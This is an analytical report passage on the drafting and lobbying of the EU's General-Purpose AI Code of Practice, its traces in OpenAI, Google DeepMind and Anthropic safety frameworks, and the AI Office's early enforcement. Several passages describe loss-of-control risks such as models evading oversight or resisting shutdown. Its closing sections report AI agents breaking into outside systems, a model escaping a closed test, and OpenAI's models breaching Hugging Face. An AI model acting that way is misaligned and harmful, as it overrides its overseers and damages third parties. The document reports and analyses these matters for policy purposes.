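The second draft strengthened the provisions on fundamental rights in some ways and weakened them in others. The first draft said that companies "may" identify further risks, such as large-scale privacy violations. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to considering privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse images. But it also narrowed the entry on discrimination to illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, which left out deliberate misuse.

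The third draft put privacy, discrimination, sexual abuse images and threats to democracy on a list for "potential consideration". A company had to assess one of these risks only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it as a systemic risk. Van der Geest objected that companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

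On 25 March, current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Meyer (2025) published the letter in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, who had co-led Parliament's work on the Act. The lawmakers argued that the draft made assessments required by law "entirely voluntary", and they called narrowing the Act through a code "dangerous, undemocratic". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they also thought the text favoured large technology companies.

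The measure required a company to assess any risk that met the two conditions, so "entirely voluntary" overstated it. But the drafters had encouraged this reading, because their summary of changes described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The final Code restored part of what the lawmakers wanted. It requires each company to consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, before deciding which ones are systemic for its model. Its description of harmful manipulation again mentions democratic processes, which the third draft had left out. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, so a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

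The lawmakers probably helped bring about these changes. Benifei told Meyer that he and other former negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter, and that the experts seemed to have considered their concerns. But civil society groups had made similar criticisms, so the letter may not have been decisive.

### Independent outside evaluation

The first draft required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model with systemic risk, for instance by the AI Office and other outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* argued that this went beyond the Act, whose recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Companies therefore had a reasonable legal objection, although a recital only helps to interpret the law.

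The drafters recorded more about who asked for what on outside evaluation than on most measures. Providers told them that too few organisations could do the work and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared it could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would need an outsider's permission to release a model. Some participants wanted the measure to be entirely voluntary, while others asked for stricter requirements than those in the first draft.

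In response, the second draft required outside evaluation of a risk only if a company could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company that found no qualified evaluator could do the work internally and explain why. It could also release a model despite an evaluator's objections, provided it recorded the disagreement.

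The third draft was broader in one respect, because it required outside evaluation for every systemic risk a company identified. A company was exempt if its model was similar to, or derived from, one that had already passed a risk assessment. The drafters also gave companies until November 2025 to find evaluators, and let them reject any who would not protect confidential information.

In the third draft, a company could use the exemption for similar models only if it knew enough about the earlier model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The drafters assumed companies knew enough about their own models and fully open-source ones, but a company would usually know much less about a competitor's closed model. A developer could therefore often avoid a new outside evaluation for a small update to its own model, but normally not for its most capable model yet.

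The final Code still required outside evaluation, with exceptions that companies had argued for. It dropped the November 2025 grace period and raised the suggested length of a public call for evaluators from two weeks in the third draft to 20 business days.

Rules on access after release changed too. The second draft called for "non-restrictive access" for outside researchers and suggested granting it within 30 days of a request. After objections, the drafters said that ordinary access through a company's servers was enough and dropped the suggested time limit along with all the draft's other performance indicators. But they also added free credits for researchers to test models.

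### Copyright and publication

Companies appear to have won their clearest concession on copyright. The first draft required companies to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting to use another party's dataset. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures in the early drafts would make them prove their own compliance and "reverse the burden of proof". In a document for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

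The third draft contained six copyright measures, one of which asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about datasets from other parties. The final Code dropped that measure, and EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted five in the final version.

Each change brought the text closer to what the companies wanted. Someone from a non-profit told the campaigners that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The drafters may also have worried about going beyond existing copyright law, but company influence is likely because they repeatedly retreated on the same disputed measure. Authors' groups had wanted stronger rules because authors often cannot tell whether a company trained a model on their work.

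The drafters also relaxed a requirement to publish safety frameworks and reports on each model. In the third draft, they wrote that publishing such documents was already "a common practice in the industry", but that the Act justified requiring it only where necessary to assess or reduce risks. The final Code kept this condition. A signatory may therefore be able to follow the Code while publishing less than some companies did voluntarily.

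### Pressure from the US government

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to tighten the rules on American technology companies. That month the Trump administration also threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined those companies. The Code's third draft was then in progress, so American pressure could have affected it. Benifei thought the pressure was real, but said weakening the Code would never satisfy the administration.

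The US Mission to the EU later objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 30 April 2025). According to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

The letter is unlikely to explain the changes in the third draft, which came out seven weeks before news of the letter. The Commission did not grant the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August as planned. The letter might have affected smaller changes between April and July, but no public record shows a drafter or official attributing any wording to it.

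### Refusing to sign as a bargaining tool

Companies could bargain over the Code because signing it was voluntary. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies threaten not to sign.

In early 2025, well before the Code was final, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign it without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. About a week later, Virkkunen promised at the Paris summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft came out a month after that, with softer wording on copyright and discrimination.

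This sequence is consistent with companies successfully threatening not to sign, but the evidence is incomplete. Virkkunen did not write the Code, and the chairs attributed their changes to participants' feedback, which included the same objections that companies were making in public. Showing whether the risk of losing signatures changed a particular measure would require the minutes of a meeting between officials and the chairs.

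Google eventually signed, but Meta did not. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta had made a similar complaint about the second draft, calling it "regulatory overreach" in a lobby paper. The later concessions may have been too small for Meta, or it may have objected to the whole approach.

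Nemitz and Oueslati suggested that American companies used their refusal to sign the Code to show support for a US government hostile to European digital rules. They noted that Meta had announced its position months before it could have read the final text. The early date suggests that Meta was using its signature as leverage or objected more broadly to the Code, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted to please the US government.

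xAI made a narrower choice. It said at the end of July that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety and security chapter. But it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. The Code's three separate chapters made this possible, and xAI rejected the copyright chapter even after the drafters had weakened it.

### What a non-signatory must still do

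A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk, but it has to design its own way of showing that it does. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, a company that uses different tests or safeguards must show that these meet the Act's requirements as effectively as the Code's measures would.

Refusing could also create legal risks in the United States. Nemitz and Oueslati predicted that American courts might treat a failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence if a model caused harm. They cited no case where this had happened. A company could also argue that a voluntary European code does not set the standard of care in an American court.

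These drawbacks weakened a threat to refuse to sign, because a company that rejected the Code would still have to follow the law. When Nemitz and Oueslati wrote their article, the Commission could also still give the Code general validity across the EU without the companies' signatures.

### The case for involving companies closely

The drafters had good reasons to listen to companies, because companies held most of the technical knowledge and Article 56 gave them a role in the drafting. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the procedure could be seen as a compromise, since it gave providers direct access and also included civil society groups, even though the Act did not require their inclusion.

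Some of the changes look like practical corrections. The second draft would have required companies to keep monitoring models after retiring them. The drafters dropped this requirement because it seemed hard to meet for models whose weights anyone can download, as the developer cannot see who still has a copy. They also stopped asking companies to forecast when a model would cause outcomes such as widespread economic damage, and instead asked when it would gain dangerous capabilities, which participants had said were easier to predict.

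The drafters also made some requirements stricter. The third draft introduced fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents and raised the minimum period for keeping incident records from 12 to 36 months. The same draft removed a requirement to reassess models every six months, but the final Code normally requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models that often.

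## What did the Act change in companies' published safety frameworks?

The Code's effect is easiest to see in documents that companies wrote for regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a compliance framework alongside their voluntary policies, and OpenAI's repeats passages of the Code almost word for word. Google DeepMind instead revised its framework, adopting some of the Code's terms and one of its risk categories. But much of the content of these documents is older than the Code, and some of the rest comes from a California law.

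### California's frontier AI law

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Commission published the Code. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Since January 2026, these companies have had to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it.

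The California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The Code covers most of the same subjects, so a company that adds a yearly review, for example, could be following either text. California also built on company practice. The law's opening findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice.

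The definition of catastrophic risk is easier to trace. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
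- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk contains no such figures or list of crimes.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU AI Act. The document is the framework that California requires and, for the EU, the public summary of the fuller safety and security framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office as a signatory of the Code. OpenAI has therefore documented the laws' influence itself, and comparing the texts shows which law each passage came from.

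| OpenAI's framework | California's law | The Code | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same figures, but serious injuries also count | No figures | California |
| Risks from internal models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Almost the same phrase | Covers internal use in other words | California |
| Four risk categories | No manipulation category | Same four | Code |
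| Six-monthly decision on updating Model Reports | No equivalent | Updated report every six months, with exceptions | Code |
| Exception for "similarly safe or safer" models | No equivalent | Same phrase | Code |
| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | Asks for "internal governance practices" | Asks for "systemic risk oversight" | Code |
| Changelog published within 30 days | Justification published within 30 days | Changelog | Both |
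| Review at least every 12 months | Yearly review | Review every 12 months | Either |
| Plan to correct failures to follow the framework | No equivalent | Remediation plan | Code |

OpenAI took its threshold for severe harm from California. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold leaves out serious injuries, so an accident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The threshold is one part of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the full definition may still cover such an accident. But OpenAI uses the same definition for the EU, where the Act sets no minimum number of deaths and also counts harm to fundamental rights and to society.

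OpenAI took its definitions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from the Code, and kept the Code's list of "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". It made one small change, replacing the Code's "This includes" with "such as by". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, whereas "such as" only introduces examples.

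OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on both laws in one sentence. The first half, like the Code, refers to people being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second half adds evading a developer's controls and California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

Smaller details also suggest that OpenAI took wording from the Code. OpenAI spells "systemic risk modelling" the British way, then "threat modeling" the American way a paragraph later. "Systemic risk modelling" is a defined term in the Code, whose drafters avoided "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. OpenAI's security chapter repeats the Code's awkward heading "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" word for word, and the three headings around it are identical or nearly identical to the Code's.

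OpenAI also edited its older text. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks with the Code. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that the Preparedness Framework named academics, outside experts, an industry body and the US government among those whose feedback OpenAI considers. The new document has nearly the same list but adds "the European Commission".

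The Code asks for oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body. OpenAI assigned this role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU, although the Code doesn't tell companies to use a European subsidiary. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether that board can stop a release.

### Old categories under new names

The Code's four categories look like an expansion of OpenAI's policy, which tracked three. Comparing how each document treats them shows a smaller change.

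| Category in the Code | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Three tiers, with safeguards mainly for biological and chemical threats; research continues on the others |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
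| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | No tiers; exploratory |

Some of the tiers are older too. In April 2025, a model met OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The same test, including the 2021 baseline, now defines Tier 2. OpenAI renamed the threshold and fitted it into the Code's structure, but did not set a new limit.

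### Where OpenAI promises less than the Code requires

OpenAI's wording is weaker than the Code's in several places. For example, the Code requires a company to give the AI Office an updated Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report once every six months.

Both texts make exceptions if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already judged safe. OpenAI cites the Code's appendix by number for the last exception.

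The Code's first exception refers to a model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as use tools), while OpenAI's mentions only capabilities, and only "material" changes to them. If a company let an existing model send emails and make payments for customers, the model's affordances would change but its capabilities would not. The Code could then require an update that OpenAI's exception would waive. Another clause in OpenAI's framework might still lead to an update, because it covers new integrations that materially increase risk.

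OpenAI's public framework also commits to less testing than the Code requires. The Code requires lighter tests at trigger points that the company must describe and justify, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them. The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators before release, but OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" outside input. The Code also requires a forecast of when a company's models will reach a higher tier, which OpenAI's public framework does not include.

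OpenAI may still be complying with the Code, which allows a shortened public version. The copy for the AI Office could contain the forecasts and firmer commitments, and the Code binds OpenAI as a signatory even where the public summary is vague. But an outsider reading that summary could not hold the company to everything the Code requires.

### Harmful manipulation as a test case

California's law does not require companies to assess manipulation. Its closest provision covers a model that commits theft "by false pretense" without human supervision. That might include automated fraud, but not a campaign to sway voters. A company that added manipulation to its framework after July 2025 was therefore unlikely to be responding to California's law.

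| Date | Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | Tracks persuasion |
| March 2025 | Third draft of the Code | Requires assessment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework | Drops persuasion |
| July 2025 | Final Code | Requires assessment |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Adds a capability threshold |
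| December 2025 | Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework | Not mentioned |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Included, without tiers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's description of its compliance framework | Included |

OpenAI provides the strongest evidence. It removed persuasion from its voluntary policy five weeks after the third draft of the Code had listed manipulation as a mandatory risk, so it was not trying to align that policy with the draft. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible to count. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Manipulation then returned in a document written for regulators.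 OpenAI had deliberately stopped tracking this risk, so the Code is by far the best explanation for its return.

The new section is thin, however. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, audiences and distribution, which a test of the model alone cannot capture.

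The Code calls for model evaluations of every identified systemic risk, and manipulation is always one of them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code as also requiring measurable thresholds for each identified risk. Judging by its public text, OpenAI has named manipulation as required but has not set the required threshold for it. Monitoring also starts only once people are using the model, so it cannot inform the release decision.

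Google DeepMind has shown that some testing for manipulation is possible before release. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. The company still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory.

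It is harder to tell when **Anthropic** began covering manipulation. In a December 2025 announcement about California's law, Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyber offence, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, but did not mention manipulation. Anthropic's description of the framework, as updated in July 2026, does include it. The first version may already have covered manipulation, or Anthropic may have added it later.

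In July, the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework described that month added cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and manipulation. Either California's law or the Code could explain the first two additions, but of the two, only the Code explains manipulation.

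Anthropic had already studied how persuasive its models were, and the rest of the compliance framework was not very new either. It contains safeguards, protection of model weights, incident response and tiers for assessing models, and Anthropic wrote that much of it "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

**Google DeepMind** had the best reason, apart from the Code, to add manipulation to its framework. Its February 2025 version covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately hides its aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company added a manipulation threshold in September, ten weeks after the final Code was published. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the addition to the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people and does not mention the Code. This explanation is credible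 because a 2023 paper on extreme risks, led by Google DeepMind's Toby Shevlane, had already listed persuasion and manipulation among the abilities that developers should test for.

The wording still suggests that the Code played a part. Both texts use the term "harmful manipulation", and both refer to changing beliefs and behaviour, high stakes, and influence over repeated exchanges. The same update added scenarios in which a model interferes with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" its operations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) presented this addition as a response to recent models that had schemed and deceived in tests, but the three verbs appear in the same order in the Code. Google's research probably enabled it to write a threshold for manipulation, while the Code may have influenced the threshold's name and timing.

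### Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision

The next version contains more of the Code's language. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "high-impact capabilities", a term defined in the AI Act, and "model-independent information", the Code's name for evidence such as literature reviews and incident data. The company now reassesses a model if a change could seriously weaken "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The Code uses nearly the same words for when a company must update its Model Report, and such a long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

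Google lists METR, OpenAI and both of Anthropic's frameworks among the work that informed its own framework, but not the Code. Google could therefore have taken some terms from Anthropic's compliance framework, though it had also signed the Code and had to know the original wording.

The revision also raised the security standard for models that could enable serious misuse. Earlier versions recommended level 2 of RAND's security scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post on a blog by staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a government. These protections include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams and round-the-clock incident response.

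This closely matches the Code's security goal. The Code requires protection against insiders and against outside attackers resembling RAND's third class, one class above those level 2 is meant to stop. A company that relied on level 2 alone would probably have fallen short. The new standard costs money to meet, so it is better evidence of influence than borrowed vocabulary. But according to the post, concern about insiders was growing anyway. Google can also still accept lower security if it judges that level adequate, for example because similar models have the same protection.

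Google also added "tracked capability levels", which trigger safeguards at a lower level of harm than its existing thresholds. There is one for weapons and one for a model's ability to hide its behaviour from people, but none for manipulation. The Code lets companies choose their own tiers, so it does not specifically explain why Google added these.

### METR's template

A company that signed the Code had to turn a long list of duties into its own policy. METR made this easier by publishing a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), as an editable file in the public domain. An early version followed the Code's third draft, and the August 2025 version followed the final text. METR expanded it to cover California's law that November.

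The template rewrites the Code's duties for "Signatories" as commitments by the company, using "we". It follows the Code's steps in order, from identifying risks to updating the framework, and leaves blanks for details only the company can know. For example, the company fills in the probability that its models will exceed their current tier within a certain number of months, then explains its assumptions. A key shows whether each passage comes from the Code, California's law or neither.

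METR also had to supply details that the Code leaves open. A model reaches METR's example tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It reaches the example tier for chemical and biological weapons if it makes causing more than 100 deaths much easier for non-experts. METR suggested testing at each doubling of effective compute, although the final Code doesn't specify a multiple of compute.

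METR, which specialises in testing for dangerous abilities, gave no example tier for manipulation. In the August version, it quoted the Code's definition, noted that a company should define a measurable tier, and listed possible safeguards such as publishing the instructions given to a model. This omission makes OpenAI's difficulty easier to understand and suggests that the Code required something the field did not yet have an agreed way to measure.

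Companies could have used METR's template, but similarities with it do not show that they did, because a framework written directly from the Code would share much of the same wording. A detail that METR invented, such as the threshold of 100 deaths or the eight-hour challenge, would be better evidence, but neither of these appears in OpenAI's framework. The framework also differs from the template on the six-month rule. The template commits a company to a full new risk assessment unless an exception applies, and it keeps the Code's reference to propensities and affordances. OpenAI probably worked from the Code directly, at least for that passage. It credits METR for first proposing responsible scaling policies, but not for the template.

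By November, METR had stated that it did not believe the template was state of the art or that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore copy it almost unchanged and still fall short of the Code, which requires a state-of-the-art framework.

### What Meta can show as a comparison

Meta did not sign the Code, so its framework might show how policies would have developed without the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a version dated 14 July 2025, four days after the final Code. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but not manipulation. This is consistent with signing the Code having led companies to add manipulation.

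The comparison is weak, though, partly because Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, so both had much longer to respond to the Code than Meta did. A fairer comparison would use a Meta framework written in 2026.

California's law matters less for this test. Brookings, an American think tank, includes Meta and Microsoft among the five to eight companies the law covers. If Meta later added yearly reviews or incident procedures, the law could explain why, but it could not explain Meta adding manipulation to the risks in its framework.

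One non-signatory is also too few to show whether signing made a difference. If four signatories had all added manipulation to their frameworks and only Meta had not, there would be a one-in-five chance of the exception being Meta even if signing had no effect. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories would reduce that chance only to one in eight. Meta also differs from most of the others in ways that could affect its policy, such as its history of releasing model weights openly. And since the AI Act applies to Meta too, the comparison could at best show the effect of signing the Code.

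The remaining companies provide little evidence of the Act's effect. xAI published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, a few weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter, but it had published a draft in February and would probably have finished the document without the Act. Microsoft and Amazon also published their first frameworks that February, so those frameworks are useful records of practice before the final Code. Mistral was not among the 12 companies whose policies METR compared in March 2025. A signatory without a public framework may still have given one to the AI Office.

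### New wording and new obligations

A new sentence in a framework may create an obligation, repeat a legal duty or rename an existing practice. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biology renames an existing practice. OpenAI's plan to correct failures to follow its framework repeats a duty it accepted when it signed the Code. Google's stronger security standard is closer to a new commitment, because the previous version of its framework did not include it and the company would have to do something different to meet it. These documents don't show whether companies changed their conduct.

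The public may see little of how companies meet the Code's most demanding obligations, because the full frameworks and Model Reports go to the AI Office. Comparing public documents can therefore underestimate the Code's effect on companies' obligations to the regulator. It can also overestimate the effect on safety if companies mainly copied the Code's vocabulary.

California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", and could explain some of OpenAI's cautious wording.

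It could also make some European commitments enforceable in California. OpenAI uses one document for both laws, so if it promises a decision every six months because of the Code and then misses one, California could argue that OpenAI has broken its own framework. That would be harder to argue for manipulation, which falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that it made those promises only for the EU.

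## Has the Act changed how companies test, release and report on models?

The Act has most visibly changed what companies report. OpenAI notified the AI Office of a serious incident in July 2026, before the office could fine anyone, and some companies now publish summaries of their training data because the Act requires it. There is much less evidence that the Act changed how companies test their models, and the best-known delays of AI products in Europe had other stated causes.

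### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) lists the four articles of the Act that give the Office its new powers.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
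|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | When the information supplied is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
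| 101 | Impose fines | When a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to cooperate |

Before August, European authorities depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. Anthropic, for example, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen pointed out at the time that the AI Office would soon be able to require such access.

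The office still prefers to talk to companies first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls private "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where these are not enough. The office has held such dialogues since 2025, so companies may have changed their tests or safeguards in response without any public record. Article 93 also lets a company offer its own commitments during a dialogue about a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

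### The maximum fine

Article 101 ties the maximum fine to a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. If T is that turnover in euros:

Maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the limit stays at €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory lose 15 per cent of it. Above that, the limit grows with the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of roughly $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the maximum would be:

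0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion

An actual fine would probably be far smaller, because the Commission must consider how serious and how long the breach was and keep the penalty proportionate. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, but the Commission's recent fine on Google under that law was €890 million, well under 1 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission therefore has a political reason, too, to be cautious with its first fine under the AI Act.

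Companies could be fined long after a breach. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a total of ten years.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them, but did not name any (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the office had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

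The safety questions concerned three subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

All three correspond to measures in the Code. Companies had resisted mandatory outside evaluation while the Code was being drafted, and OpenAI says in its public compliance framework only that it "may" seek outside input. The office can use the request to find out what a company does in practice where its published policy is vague.

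The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, these included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then risks a fine for failing to reply.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models fall under the general-purpose or systemic-risk rules, drafted the documentation, and appointed a representative in the EU. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to meet the requirements of its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents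 model providers, so he has seen the supervision first-hand but has a commercial interest in companies preparing for it. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

### Who does the supervising

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. In June, the Commission had counted 40 of 140 staff as working on AI safety. The differences are small and may come from when staff were counted or who was counted as working on safety.

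These teams are small for the work. If the compliance team handled the copyright requests alone, it would have about one person for each company that received a request. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

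Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

### Formal steps up to December 2026

The Commission began to speak more harshly in public in September, after reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' systems. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the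 European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Constantin attributes this to Euronews and had not verified it independently. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later round, because Virkkunen spoke publicly about the topics but did not name the companies.

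*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and by early December the Commission had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or a withdrawal under these rules.

The outcome of the investigation may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Companies can argue that the model was still in testing, and the Commission can reply that the test had reached the real world, whether or not the company intended it. If the companies are right, the law would not cover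 some of the most serious incidents because they happened before release.

### Incident reporting and the Hugging Face case

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The first prominent test of this requirement came a year later, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models.

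Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

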